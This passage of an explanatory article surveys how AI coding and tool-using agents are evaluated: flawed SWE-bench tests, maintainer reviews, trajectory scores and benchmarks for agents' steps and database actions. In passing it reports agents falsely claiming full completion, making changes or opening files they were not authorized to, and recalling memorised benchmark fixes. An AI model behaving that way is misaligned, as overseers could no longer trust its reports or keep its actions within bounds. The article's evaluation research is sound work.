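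- **Pass-to-Pass** tests already pass and should keep passing.

The agent doesn't see these tests, and its patch has to pass all of them. The new tests come from the project's own fix, so an incomplete patch can pass if they don't cover the missing part, and a correct patch can fail if it differs from the original fix in a detail they happen to check.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents many cases in which tests rejected correct patches. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that experts screened in 2024. OpenAI audited the 138 that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required one particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description didn't mention. One task's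 tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another name fails.

The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full set. The audit provides little evidence about tests that are too weak, because it looked at tasks that o3 failed, and o3 would rarely fail a task whose tests accept almost any patch.

OpenAI also found that the models' training data included some of the fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't mention, and the model's reasoning trace included information about that parameter from a later version of the software.

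OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, while engineers in a separate review judged 34.1% to be broken. Weak tests, which this audit did look for, were the main problem in 4.1% of tasks according to the first review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so the true figures could be higher.

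### What maintainers would merge

Tests don't check whether code is readable or follows a project's conventions, but the project's maintainers do before they merge a change. A study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, suggested that automatic scoring overestimates how useful agents are (METR, 2025). The study covered only 18 tasks, and METR's staff reviewed the code themselves.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models. The patches covered 95 tasks, and 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

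Reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The average score from the tests was 24 percentage points higher than the score from the maintainers. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

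The maintainers rejected some passing patches because they left the issue unsolved or broke other code, but rejected others only for poor code quality, so this doesn't mean that half of the passing patches were wrong. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to do what the issue asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was weaker than the Anthropic models.

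The agents were at a disadvantage in this comparison because they had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. But METR also helped the agents by deleting leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rejection rate may be quite different for current agents.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The maintainers would have merged a patch for only one of those issues. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that tests often reject correct work, but OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and a patch that fails a flawed test can still be wrong. The maintainers also required more than working code, and METR's estimate is imprecise because it covers only 27 issues.

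### How AgentLens scores the route

Two agents can write the same patch even when one finds the cause of the bug first and the other tries edit after edit until something works. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) try to measure this difference. They collected runs by eight models on SWE-bench Verified, all using the open-source agent software OpenHands. Their method needs at least five passing runs per task. The 47 tasks that met this requirement had 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

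**Labelling the actions.** Fixed rules assign each action to exploration (reading and searching), implementation (editing), verification (testing and checking) or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label can depend on earlier actions, so reading a file is normally exploration but counts as verification if the agent has already edited that file. Five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 actions, and at least five of the seven agreed on 96% of them. The rules matched the consensus label 93.8% of the time.

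The program builds a reference by merging five passing runs of the same task into a graph. Runs that begin with equivalent actions share a path, which branches where their approaches differ. Two search commands can count as equivalent even if they use different tools. The run being scored is never part of its own reference.

**Comparing the run with the reference.** Four signals, each on a scale from 0 to 100, make up the combined score:

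| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | Whether the run contains the reference's actions in roughly the right order | 0.20 |
| Coverage | The share of the reference's actions that appear in the run, in any order | 0.15 |
| Coherence | Whether the run moves forward without backtracking or blind repetition | 0.30 |
| Temporal profile | Whether the mix of action types in each third of the run resembles the reference | 0.35 |

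A run with signals of 40, 30, 80 and 70 scores 8 + 4.5 + 24 + 24.5 = 61.

Coherence is the only signal that doesn't use the reference. Before rescaling, the formula is:

**Coherence** = forward moves / (forward moves + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries / all moves)

Going from exploration to implementation, for example, is a forward move, and going from verification back to exploration is a backward one. A run that explores, edits and tests has a coherence of 1. If the test fails and the agent rereads the code, edits it again and passes, the run has four forward moves and one backward move, so its coherence falls to 0.8. The formula therefore penalizes an agent for responding sensibly to a failed test.

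Sahoo and colleagues label passing runs using a second score instead of the combined score. They calculate it from coherence, structural alignment and three other comparisons with the reference, plus 10 points if the run passed. A passing run is Ideal at 70 or above, Solid from 47 up to 70, and a Lucky Pass below 47. Of the passing runs, 229 (20.2%) were Ideal, 785 (69.1%) were Solid and 122 (10.7%) were Lucky Passes.

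| Model | Rank by pass rate | Rank by quality | Runs passed | Quality of passing runs | Lucky Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 87.9% | 66.2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 86.8% | 67.4 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6 | 77.3% | 56.7 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4 | 7 | 64.6% | 56.1 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 8 | 59.9% | 54.7 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 | 5 | 45.9% | 58.3 | 15.3% |
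| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 4 | 42.9% | 59.2 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 3 | 34.9% | 63.4 | 4.1% |

The last column is a share of each model's passing runs. GPT-4o rises from last by pass rate to third by quality, but that doesn't mean it programs better than the models below it, because the quality score leaves out failed runs. Easier tasks don't seem to explain its rise, though, because the order of the models is the same on the 22 tasks that all eight solved at least once.

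Sahoo and colleagues sort the Lucky Passes into five types:

- **Brute force (42 runs):** the agent repeats or cycles through attempts until one works.
- **Incomplete implementation (41):** the agent appears to make only part of the fix.
- **Minimal and unverified (19):** the agent makes a quick edit and stops without testing it. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of these.
- **Divergent but valid (15):** the agent takes a sound approach that the reference doesn't contain.
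- **Excessive exploration (5):** the agent keeps searching without a clear purpose. All five runs are by GPT-4.1.

In one GPT-4.1 run, the agent made the correct one-line edit at step 6 and the tests passed at step 43. The agent then reread the same folders for 57 more steps. The run used 2.6 million tokens, which the pass rate doesn't reflect.

### Testing the Lucky Pass label

AgentLens doesn't assess whether an agent understood the bug, so a Lucky Pass is different from a lucky hit in security, where a judge has compared the model's explanation with the known cause.

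Sahoo and colleagues chose the combined score's weights and cut-off to separate passing from failing runs as well as possible in a pilot set of 278 runs. A low score therefore means that a run resembles runs that failed. On the main set, the combined score separated passes from failures with an AUROC of 0.766, so any useful cut-off will misclassify some passing runs, and some Lucky Passes may be such errors.

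Sahoo and colleagues also took the cut-off from a different score. The best cut-off for the combined score was 46.4, which they rounded up to 47 and applied to the second score. That score has different components and gives every passing run 10 extra points. Without those points, the same cut-off would label more runs as Lucky Passes. The 10.7% figure therefore depends heavily on an arbitrary cut-off, but the ranking of models by average quality doesn't use it.

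Sahoo and colleagues describe Lucky Passes as runs with problems such as regression cycles, blind retries and missing verification. But most kinds of waste are much more common in Ideal runs:

| Share of runs with | Ideal | Lucky Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Regression loops | 47.6% | 18.0% |
| Blind retries | 44.5% | 39.3% |
| Redundant steps | 57.2% | 24.6% |
| Cyclic patterns | 41.5% | 15.6% |

An Ideal run wastes about 13 steps in total on average and a Lucky Pass about 7, although blind retries waste more steps in the Lucky Passes that have them (11.4 against 2.7). Ideal runs tend to be long, so they may still waste a smaller share of their steps.

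Nearly all Lucky Passes (99.2%) depart early from the reference. AgentLens also reports missing verification in 94.3% of them, although 65 of the 122 included at least some verification. Comparisons with the reference make up 65% of the second score's weight, so an unusual run can score badly even if the agent worked carefully. In one run on the documentation tool Sphinx, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced the bug, fixed it and tested the fix, but scored 37 because its approach matched only 11% of the reference. Excluding the 15 divergent but valid runs lowers the Lucky Pass rate to 9.4%, but other sound approaches may have ended up in other categories.

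The incomplete implementations need a separate check. AgentLens infers that a fix is partial mainly because the run has little in common with the reference, without identifying a case where the patch fails. Some of these labels look doubtful. In two Lucky Passes on the same task, the agent never edited the project's source code, according to the case descriptions. Those runs shouldn't pass, because the Fail-to-Pass tests fail on the original code. The program may have missed an edit, or the recorded pass may be wrong. This task accounts for 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes.

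Even an accurate description of the agent's route to a patch wouldn't show what the agent understood. In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, Zhuo and Liu (2026) studied 408 runs in which an agent explored software projects, and they caution that a trajectory records what the agent did but not why. An agent may understand a bug well and still need several attempts to get an unfamiliar tool to work. A short, direct run may come from memory, since OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4.5 could recite parts of a SWE-bench fix.

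A better test would be to give maintainers patches from Ideal runs and Lucky Passes without saying which is which. If they rejected more of the Lucky Passes, that would suggest that the label reflects the quality of the code as well as the route. For now, AgentLens is most useful for describing habits, such as Opus 4.6's tendency to stop without testing.

### Scoring routes without a task reference

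Graphectory, an earlier method by Liu, Chen and colleagues, also turns both successful and failed runs into graphs and measures their structure. According to Sahoo and colleagues, it doesn't combine its measurements into a quality score or compare a run with a merged reference. It therefore doesn't penalize an agent for departing from other agents' solutions, but users have to decide which patterns are good.

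Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, score runs to decide which ones to use as training data. Their Trajectory Quality Score (TQS) needs neither a reference nor an LLM judge. It is a weighted average of seven measures:

| Measure | A run scores well if | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Observation focus | the text that the tools return becomes less varied than at the start | 0.30 |
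| Intent and action | the agent does the kind of thing it said it would do | 0.25 |
| Narrowing scope | the agent works on fewer files as the run goes on | 0.10 |
| Tool variety | the agent doesn't get stuck using one tool | 0.10 |
| Response to errors | the agent changes its action or the files it works on after an error | 0.10 |
| No obvious faults | the agent doesn't stop early, fail to edit anything or repeat commands in a loop | 0.10 |
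| Timing of the first edit | the first successful edit comes 20% to 50% of the way through | 0.05 |

The timing measure falls gradually outside its window. An edit 70% of the way through is 0.2 past the end of the window and scores exp(−0.2² / (2 × 0.2²)) = 0.61. All seven measures are rough signs of good work. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that observation focus, for example, can also rise when an agent is stuck in a loop.

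Like AgentLens, TQS depends partly on the difference between passing and failing runs. It includes only measures that ranked a passing run above a failing run of the same task more than half the time. But Li, Liu and colleagues also tested whether the finished score was useful for training. They selected sets of 1,024 runs in different ways from a pool of runs that had all passed their tests, trained a copy of Qwen3-Coder-30B on each set, and tested the resulting models on SWE-bench Verified.

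| Training runs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Lowest TQS | 21.8% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| Highest TQS, matched to the random set's lengths | 27.0% |
| Highest TQS | 27.6% |
| Highest ratings from an LLM judge (GPT-4o) | 28.4% |

The model trained on the lowest-scoring runs did worse than the untrained one, even though all those runs had passed. This supports the idea that a pass alone is a poor criterion for choosing training data. TQS beat random selection by 14 of 500 tasks, but the researchers trained only one model on each set, so this advantage could be due to chance. The 29-task gap between the models trained on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring runs is more convincing.

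The LLM judge did slightly better but would cost about $2,750 to rate the 38,382 eligible runs, while TQS can score the full collection of 258,134 for less than a dollar. When software engineering students compared pairs of successful runs on the same task, they preferred the one with the higher TQS in 78.7% of the pairs with a consistent verdict. But Li, Liu and colleagues note that TQS doesn't check whether a patch fixes the root cause.

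### Whether the reasoning is right

Judging the reasoning requires comparing what the model wrote with what the code does. *Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced CodeRQ-Bench, a set of 732 reasoning traces that experts marked as correct or incorrect. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces for the first two tasks in the table and GPT-4o wrote the others.

| Task | Traces | Reasoning correct |
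|---|---|---|
| Writing functions (CoderEval) | 230 | 70 (30%) |
| Fixing issues (SWE-bench) | 111 | 21 (19%) |
| Summarizing code (ClassEval) | 139 | 112 (81%) |
| Detecting bugs (DebugBench) | 252 | 153 (61%) |

Li, Chen and colleagues labelled two of the sets themselves, one for summarizing and one for bug detection. Three experts judged each trace in these sets and agreed almost perfectly. Among other requirements, the reasoning had to describe the code's behaviour correctly and not contradict itself.

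Li, Chen and colleagues report that 21 of 111 SWE-bench traces were correct, but they don't report how many of the 111 patches passed the tests. We therefore can't calculate how often a patch passed despite wrong reasoning. If most of the patches failed, it is no surprise that most of the reasoning was wrong.

The published results allow a better estimate for bug detection. They include the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to the share of positive cases when a scorer does no better than chance. The scorers closest to chance at predicting whether GPT-4o's verdict was correct had an area of about 0.84. This suggests that about 84% of the verdicts were right, compared with 61% of the traces. If so, at least a fifth of the traces led to a correct verdict through faulty reasoning.

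CoderEval may contain no cases of bad reasoning behind correct code. All seven scorers have exactly the same results there for predicting correct reasoning as for predicting correct code, which would happen if the two sets of labels were identical, although it could also be a copying error. If the labels are identical, CoderEval can't be used to test whether a scorer recognizes bad reasoning when the code is correct.

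#### Five ways that scorers fail

Li, Chen and colleagues examined three existing scorers. ReCEval uses an entailment model, while SocREval and CaSE are LLM judges. SocREval writes its own answer before assessing the trace, and CaSE judges each step using only the question and the steps before it. Counting a score in the upper half of a scorer's range as approval, the researchers found that the scorers were wrong 1,069 times, approving 709 incorrect traces and rejecting 360 correct ones.

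GPT-5.2 diagnosed each mistake and grouped the causes into five types. A mistake can have more than one cause. In a manual check of 65 cases, 61 of the diagnoses were valid.

- **No evidence.** The scorer accepts a plausible claim without checking it. One trace used Python's `logging.shutdown()` to reset the logging system. CaSE gave it full marks, but the documentation says that this function is for when a program exits and that the program shouldn't use logging afterwards. Of the mistakes of this type, 85% were approvals of incorrect traces.
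- **Ambiguity.** The scorer doesn't notice that the task leaves something open. A task asked for a function that sets some options for the language R, without saying which ones. The model made up specific settings, and both LLM judges approved.
- **Combining step scores.** A few bad step scores can sink a good trace, as with the minimum rule described earlier. CaSE judged 16 of 18 steps in a correct trace to be fine, but it gave zeros to two section headings and the whole trace got the lowest score. About 75% of the mistakes of this type were rejections of correct traces.
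- **Copying its own error.** This affects only SocREval. A task asked for a list of "silenced" arguments, and the model assumed that these were the ones set to `False`. SocREval had made the same unsupported assumption in its own answer and gave the trace full marks. Nearly all mistakes of this type (97%) were approvals of incorrect traces.
- **Misreading code.** This affects only ReCEval, whose entailment model learned from ordinary text. A correct trace said to split a version number at the dots, convert the parts to integers and return them. ReCEval treated these successive instructions as possible contradictions and scored the trace 0.21. About 91% of the mistakes of this type were rejections of correct traces.

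The approval threshold affects how often a scorer approves incorrect traces and how often it rejects correct ones. A scorer that tends to give high scores will approve many incorrect traces if the threshold is the middle of its range, even if it ranks good traces above bad ones. The examples are therefore more informative than the totals.

#### VERA's two stages

To address these failures, Li, Chen and colleagues built an LLM judge called VERA, which is unrelated to the security tool of the same name. In the first stage, the judge reads the whole trace, searches the web to check technical claims, and gives a mark *r* from 1 to 10. The program converts this to a base score from 0 to 1:

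**Base score** = (r − 1) / 9

In the second stage, the judge estimates how ambiguous the task is (*a*) and how well the reasoning deals with the ambiguity (*h*), both from 0 to 1. If *a* is at least 0.4 and *h* is below 0.5, the program subtracts a penalty:

**Penalty** = a × (1 − 2h)

The final score can't fall below zero. For the trace that invented the R settings, the judge gave a mark of 6, an ambiguity of 0.5 and a handling score of 0.2. The base score is 5/9, or 0.56, and the penalty is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which leaves 0.26. The paper reports 0.466, which doesn't match its own formula, but both scores are below 0.5, so the trace is rejected either way.

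The next table gives the AUROC for telling correct from incorrect reasoning. VERA used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Task | Best earlier scorer | VERA | VERA without web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing functions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Fixing issues | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Summarizing code | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Detecting bugs | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Li, Chen and colleagues report a gain of up to 0.26 for VERA, but that is over the weakest scorer. Its lead over the best alternative for each task is between 0.04 and 0.12. Even this lead may be slightly overstated, because the researchers used the same four datasets to identify the failures that VERA addresses and to choose its ambiguity threshold of 0.4.

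Web search made the biggest difference on SWE-bench issues, where VERA did no better than chance without it. The improvement may come from checking documentation, but SWE-bench issues and their fixes are public, so a search could also find the original solution, which wouldn't be available for a new bug. The SWE-bench set also has only 21 correct traces, so its figures are imprecise. Even if the AUROC of 0.64 is accurate, VERA would rank an incorrect trace above a correct one about a third of the time, which is too often to rely on it for accepting or rejecting individual traces.

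## Scoring the actions of tool-using agents

An agent's action can have effects that the agent can't undo, unlike a false line in a proof. A score for an agent therefore has to cover what its actions did as well as whether its reasoning makes sense.

Agents also have to explore, because they may not know how a website or database is organized until they have tried a few searches. A search that finds nothing can therefore be a reasonable step. Most tasks can also be done in several good ways. For example, a support agent can find an order by its number, by the customer's email address or by scrolling through recent sales.

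In mathematics, a solution whose steps are all valid nearly always ends with the right answer. An agent's steps are a less reliable guide to its outcome, because it can act sensibly throughout and still fail when a page is down, or make a mistake that doesn't affect the result. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence of this. They trained small models to judge whether a whole solution or run succeeded, rewarding them only for that verdict, and then tested how well the models labelled individual steps. Their analysis predicts that step labelling will improve if the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome, but not necessarily otherwise. The training raised one 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench F1 from 60.3 to 85.2, but its first-error accuracy on agents' trajectories only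 from 43.7% to 49.1%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but the smaller gain on agents' trajectories fits the prediction.

### AgentProcessBench

The agents' trajectories in that test came from AgentProcessBench, which Fan and colleagues built to measure how well judges label an agent's steps. They took 200 tasks from four existing benchmarks:

- **HotpotQA:** questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages
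- **GAIA:** research questions that require web searches and files
- **BFCL:** tasks that require a series of calls to software functions
- **τ²-Bench:** customer-service conversations in which the agent has to follow a company's policies

Five models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, attempted every task. They produced 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps, and two annotators labelled each step +1, 0 or −1. A step gets +1 if it is correct and moves the task forward, which includes correcting an earlier mistake. It gets 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little. It gets −1 if the agent misreads a result, invents evidence, breaks a policy or repeats a failed action unchanged. Later steps that depend on an error also get −1, under the propagation rule described earlier.

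In this invented example, a customer asks for a refund that the shop allows only within 30 days of purchase.

| Step | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for the order by name and finds nothing | 0 | Reasonable attempt |
| Searches by email address and finds the order | +1 | Moves the task forward |
| Reads the purchase date as May instead of March | −1 | Misreads the result |
| Refunds the order as a recent purchase | −1 | Relies on the misreading |
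| Answers a question about opening hours correctly | +1 | Doesn't depend on the mistake |

The first search gets 0 even though it failed, because the agent couldn't have known it would. LLM judges are likewise prompted to assess each step using only the information available at that point.

Fan and colleagues tested 20 judges. The table gives results for five of them, all models from early 2026 or before.

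| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview (thinking) | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 (thinking) | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 54.4% | 42.1% |

Even the best judge got the first error wrong in about a third of the trajectories. Error propagation helps explain why step accuracy was higher than first-error accuracy, because a judge that notices the effects of an error a few steps late still labels the remaining steps correctly. On the longest quarter of trajectories, first-error accuracy fell by 11 to 22 points and step accuracy by 4 to 13.

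The first-error figures may also flatter judges that approve too much, because 472 of the 1,000 trajectories succeeded, with few wrong steps among them.

Fan and colleagues examined the mistakes of two judges, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and the Qwen model in the table. Both gave +1 too often, especially the Qwen model. Neutral steps were the hardest for both judges, which usually scored them as good. The value of a search often depends on whether the agent later uses what it found, which a judge can't determine from the step itself.

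The labels also show why the share of correct steps is a poor measure of an agent. Qwen3-4B scored well by giving up early. The share also depends on the task. In failed runs, 64% of the steps were correct on BFCL but 26% on HotpotQA. BFCL ends a turn as soon as the agent sends a message without calling a tool, so a failing agent has fewer chances to add wrong steps.

### Choosing among eight runs

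Step labels can help pick the best of several attempts at a task. Fan and colleagues had five judges choose among eight runs on GAIA questions, using three rules. One rule picks the first run that the judge predicts will succeed. Another picks the run with the highest share of steps labeled +1. The third keeps only the runs predicted to succeed, then uses the step labels to choose among them.

| Judge | Predicted outcome | Share of +1 steps | Both |
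|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

For all five judges, combining the two kinds of score beat using the predicted outcome alone, by one to eight questions on a test of about 53. But the predicted outcome alone is a weak baseline because the choice is arbitrary when the judge approves several runs. Taking the most common answer among the eight runs, without a judge, was right 49.1% of the time, and only three of the five judges beat that with the combined scores.

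The gains depended on error propagation. Without it, DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking and Gemini both did worse under the combined rule than the 56.6% they had achieved by ignoring the steps. A run with one serious mistake and many tidy steps that build on it looks good if each step is judged separately. DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking did better when each step was judged separately, perhaps because it was worse at tracing which steps depended on a mistake.

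At least one of the eight runs was right for 77.4% of the questions, so all the judges left many correct answers unchosen.

### Checking calls and system state

If an agent works in a database, a program can check much of what it did without a judge. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, tested 16 systems on 555 business tasks, such as taking orders, transferring money and changing travel bookings. A language model plays the customer and sees only the agent's replies. Each task has a "contract" made up of whichever of these checks are relevant:

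- **Actions:** the agent successfully made the required calls.
- **Arguments:** the calls contained the right details, such as the account number.
- **Order:** certain calls came before others, though unrelated calls may come in between.
- **Reply:** the agent told the customer what it should have.
- **Final state:** the database holds the right records at the end.
- **Prohibitions:** the agent didn't attempt a forbidden call, use another person's details or change a protected record.

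A run succeeds only if it passes every check in its contract. In one run, the agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. It had made the required calls in the right order and its reply was fine. The run failed only the state check, because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155.

The systems succeeded on 64.3% to 83.6% of the tasks. For the four systems that Banerjee and colleagues compared this way, grading only the reply would have overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points. Most of the difference came from the action check, which alone ruled out 45 to 50 of the 555 tasks as successes. But 153 tasks have no criteria for the reply and count as successes when only the reply is graded. Some of the gap may therefore come from these tasks rather than from agents that described work they hadn't done.

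Avoiding forbidden actions is easier than completing the task. On the 165 tasks with prohibitions, agents obeyed every prohibition in 91.2% of runs but met the full contract in only 66.8%. An agent that does nothing breaks no prohibitions, so a compliance rate is not very informative without a success rate.

A list of prohibitions also covers only the harms that its author thought of. *CRM-Agent-Bench* protects specific records in only 45 of its tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead specifies which changes each task authorizes and counts any other change as a violation. It found that 12.8% of successful runs made unauthorized changes. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" more broadly, for completed tasks in which the agent broke a policy or misinformed the user.

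### Deterministic checks and LLM judges

A program gives the same verdict every time it checks the same record of a run. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, argues that such checks should replace LLM judges for questions about what evidence an agent used. GroundEval's contracts specify which sources the agent has to check and which it may not use, but not the path it should take. One score covers the answer and another covers the trajectory, both from 0 to 1:

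**Combined score** = (w_a × answer score + w_t × trajectory score) × (1 − v)²

The weights w_a and w_t add up to 1, and v is the rate of violations, such as opening files that the person in the question had no right to see. If half of an agent's actions are violations, its score falls to a quarter.

In Flynt's main example, an agent had to find out whether a page had appeared on a company's internal wiki on a certain day. The agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, said it hadn't. The page did exist, but the agent never opened it. The answer score was 0 and the trajectory score was 0.273. With a weight of 0.3 on the answer, 0.7 on the trajectory, and no violations, the combined score was 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191. Two LLM judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, scored the same response 0.90 and 0.85.

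The LLM judges in this comparison saw only the question and the agent's reply, without the log or the correct answer, so the comparison doesn't show that LLM judges are bad at checking trajectories. The agent's answer was also wrong, so an ordinary answer check would have caught the error. Flynt's central concern is right answers that rest on improper evidence, but the agent was wrong in all three worked examples. The test used one model and 96 questions about a simulated company.

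Another example better shows why the log is useful. The question was whether an employee in human resources could have known about a design discussion. The agent opened meeting transcripts that people in that role can't access. The program counted seven violations, which a judge that reads only the reply couldn't detect.

Deterministic checks can also give the same wrong verdict every time. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 runs from four widely used tests of tool use, including BFCL and τ²-Bench, and disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts (18.5%). Some checking programs rejected correct work because the agent had taken an unexpected route or left the system in a different but acceptable state. LLM judges made other mistakes, such as crediting agents with tasks they hadn't completed. They were also inconsistent, with scores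 ranging from 57.9% to 76.8% across 23 evaluations of the same set-up on one test.

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose combining programmatic checks with an LLM judge. Their benchmark, Tool-Veritas, uses a program to check facts such as whether a calendar event exists. The LLM judge assesses only what a program can't check reliably, such as whether a message to the user is adequate, and it can't overrule a failed check. *CRM-Agent-Bench* divides the scoring in much the same way. Tool-Veritas agreed with experts on 95.5% of verdicts, but this may be partly because its tasks are easier to check than those in the other four tests.

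### Partial progress

Pass-or-fail checks treat an agent that nearly finished the same as one that never started. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, measure the difference by dividing each task into subgoals that a reviewer can verify:

**Progress after step t:** P(t) = subgoals verified after step t ÷ all subgoals

**Change at step t** = P(t) − P(t − 1)

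Suppose an agent has to order two blue mugs with gift wrapping. The four subgoals are that the basket contains the right mug, the quantity is two, gift wrapping is on, and the agent has placed the order.

| Step | Verified subgoals | Progress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searches for the mug | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Puts it in the basket | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| 3. Sets the quantity to two | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
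| 4. Selects gift wrapping | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 5. Reloads the page, which resets the quantity to one | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 6. Places the order | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.25 |

The formula gives the agent credit for step 6, although ordering the wrong quantity is arguably worse than not ordering at all, so reviewers need a separate check for harmful actions. Progress is still useful for finding where an agent got stuck or moved further from the goal, but it depends on how the reviewer divides the task, as step scores do for written solutions.

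WebArena-Lite consists of 165 tasks on copies of shopping, forum, software-development and map websites. Gan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on it in four set-ups and reviewed every run that the official evaluator had rejected. In each set-up, 9 to 14 of these runs had actually succeeded, for a total of 47, or about 10% of the rejections. Counting them as successes raises the success rates by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. A common cause of the wrong rejections was a correct answer in a format that the evaluator didn't accept. Gan and colleagues didn't review the accepted runs, some of which may have been failures, so the corrected success rates could be too high.

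An agent's own estimate of its progress is a poor substitute for checking. In the most successful set-up, the agent claimed at some point to be 100% complete in 7 of the 102 failed runs. Reviewers could measure progress in 40 failed runs that used all 25 permitted steps. At the best point in each of these runs, the agent had completed 56% of its subgoals on average, and it never completed all of them. In one run on a sales report, the agent entered the right dates and reported substantial progress, but stopped before running the report.

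### Finding the target and finishing the task

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebStep, a benchmark of 1,800 tasks on ten purpose-built websites. The websites' software records what each action achieves, which avoids the slow work of reviewing screenshots by hand. It logs a series of clicks and keystrokes as a single entry, such as "search" or "open item". Many tasks include decoys, such as a product that looks right in the search results but has the wrong seller on its own page.

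The records allow separate scores for exploration and execution. Exploration succeeds if the correct item is the last one the agent opened before its first attempt to complete the task. The execution score is the success rate among runs in which exploration succeeded.

| Agent | Success | Exploration | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% |
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% |
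| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% |

The agents rank in opposite orders on exploration and execution. UI-TARS found the right item more often than GUI-Owl but was worse at completing the task afterwards. A developer would want to work on different skills in each agent, which the success rates don't show.

The exploration figures are more reliable than the execution rates because they cover the same 1,800 tasks for every agent. Each agent's execution rate covers only the tasks on which it found the target. GUI-Owl found the target on fewer tasks, and these may have been easier to complete, so it may not be better at execution.

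Chung and colleagues also check whether an agent used each type of action that appears in a shortest solution. On a question-and-answer website, Anthropic's agent used the required navigation 30 percentage points more often than OpenAI's, but opened individual items 6.7 points less often. A missing action isn't necessarily a mistake, since the shortest solution isn't the only valid one. The measure also doesn't capture whether an action achieved what the agent intended.

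### One reference path or several

Comparing an agent's actions with a recorded solution takes few resources and is repeatable, and it can detect a skipped step that doesn't affect the final state. Its main weakness is that it penalizes other good ways to complete the task. Suppose the recorded solution for a refund has three calls: find the order, check the refund policy and issue the refund. The table shows the results of three possible checks on five invented runs.

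| Run | Same calls, same order | All reference calls present | Correct final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the reference | pass | pass | pass |
| Also looks up the customer's address | fail | pass | pass |
| Issues the refund twice | fail | pass | fail |
| Skips the policy check | fail | fail | pass |
| Uses one tool that checks the policy and issues the refund | fail | fail | pass |

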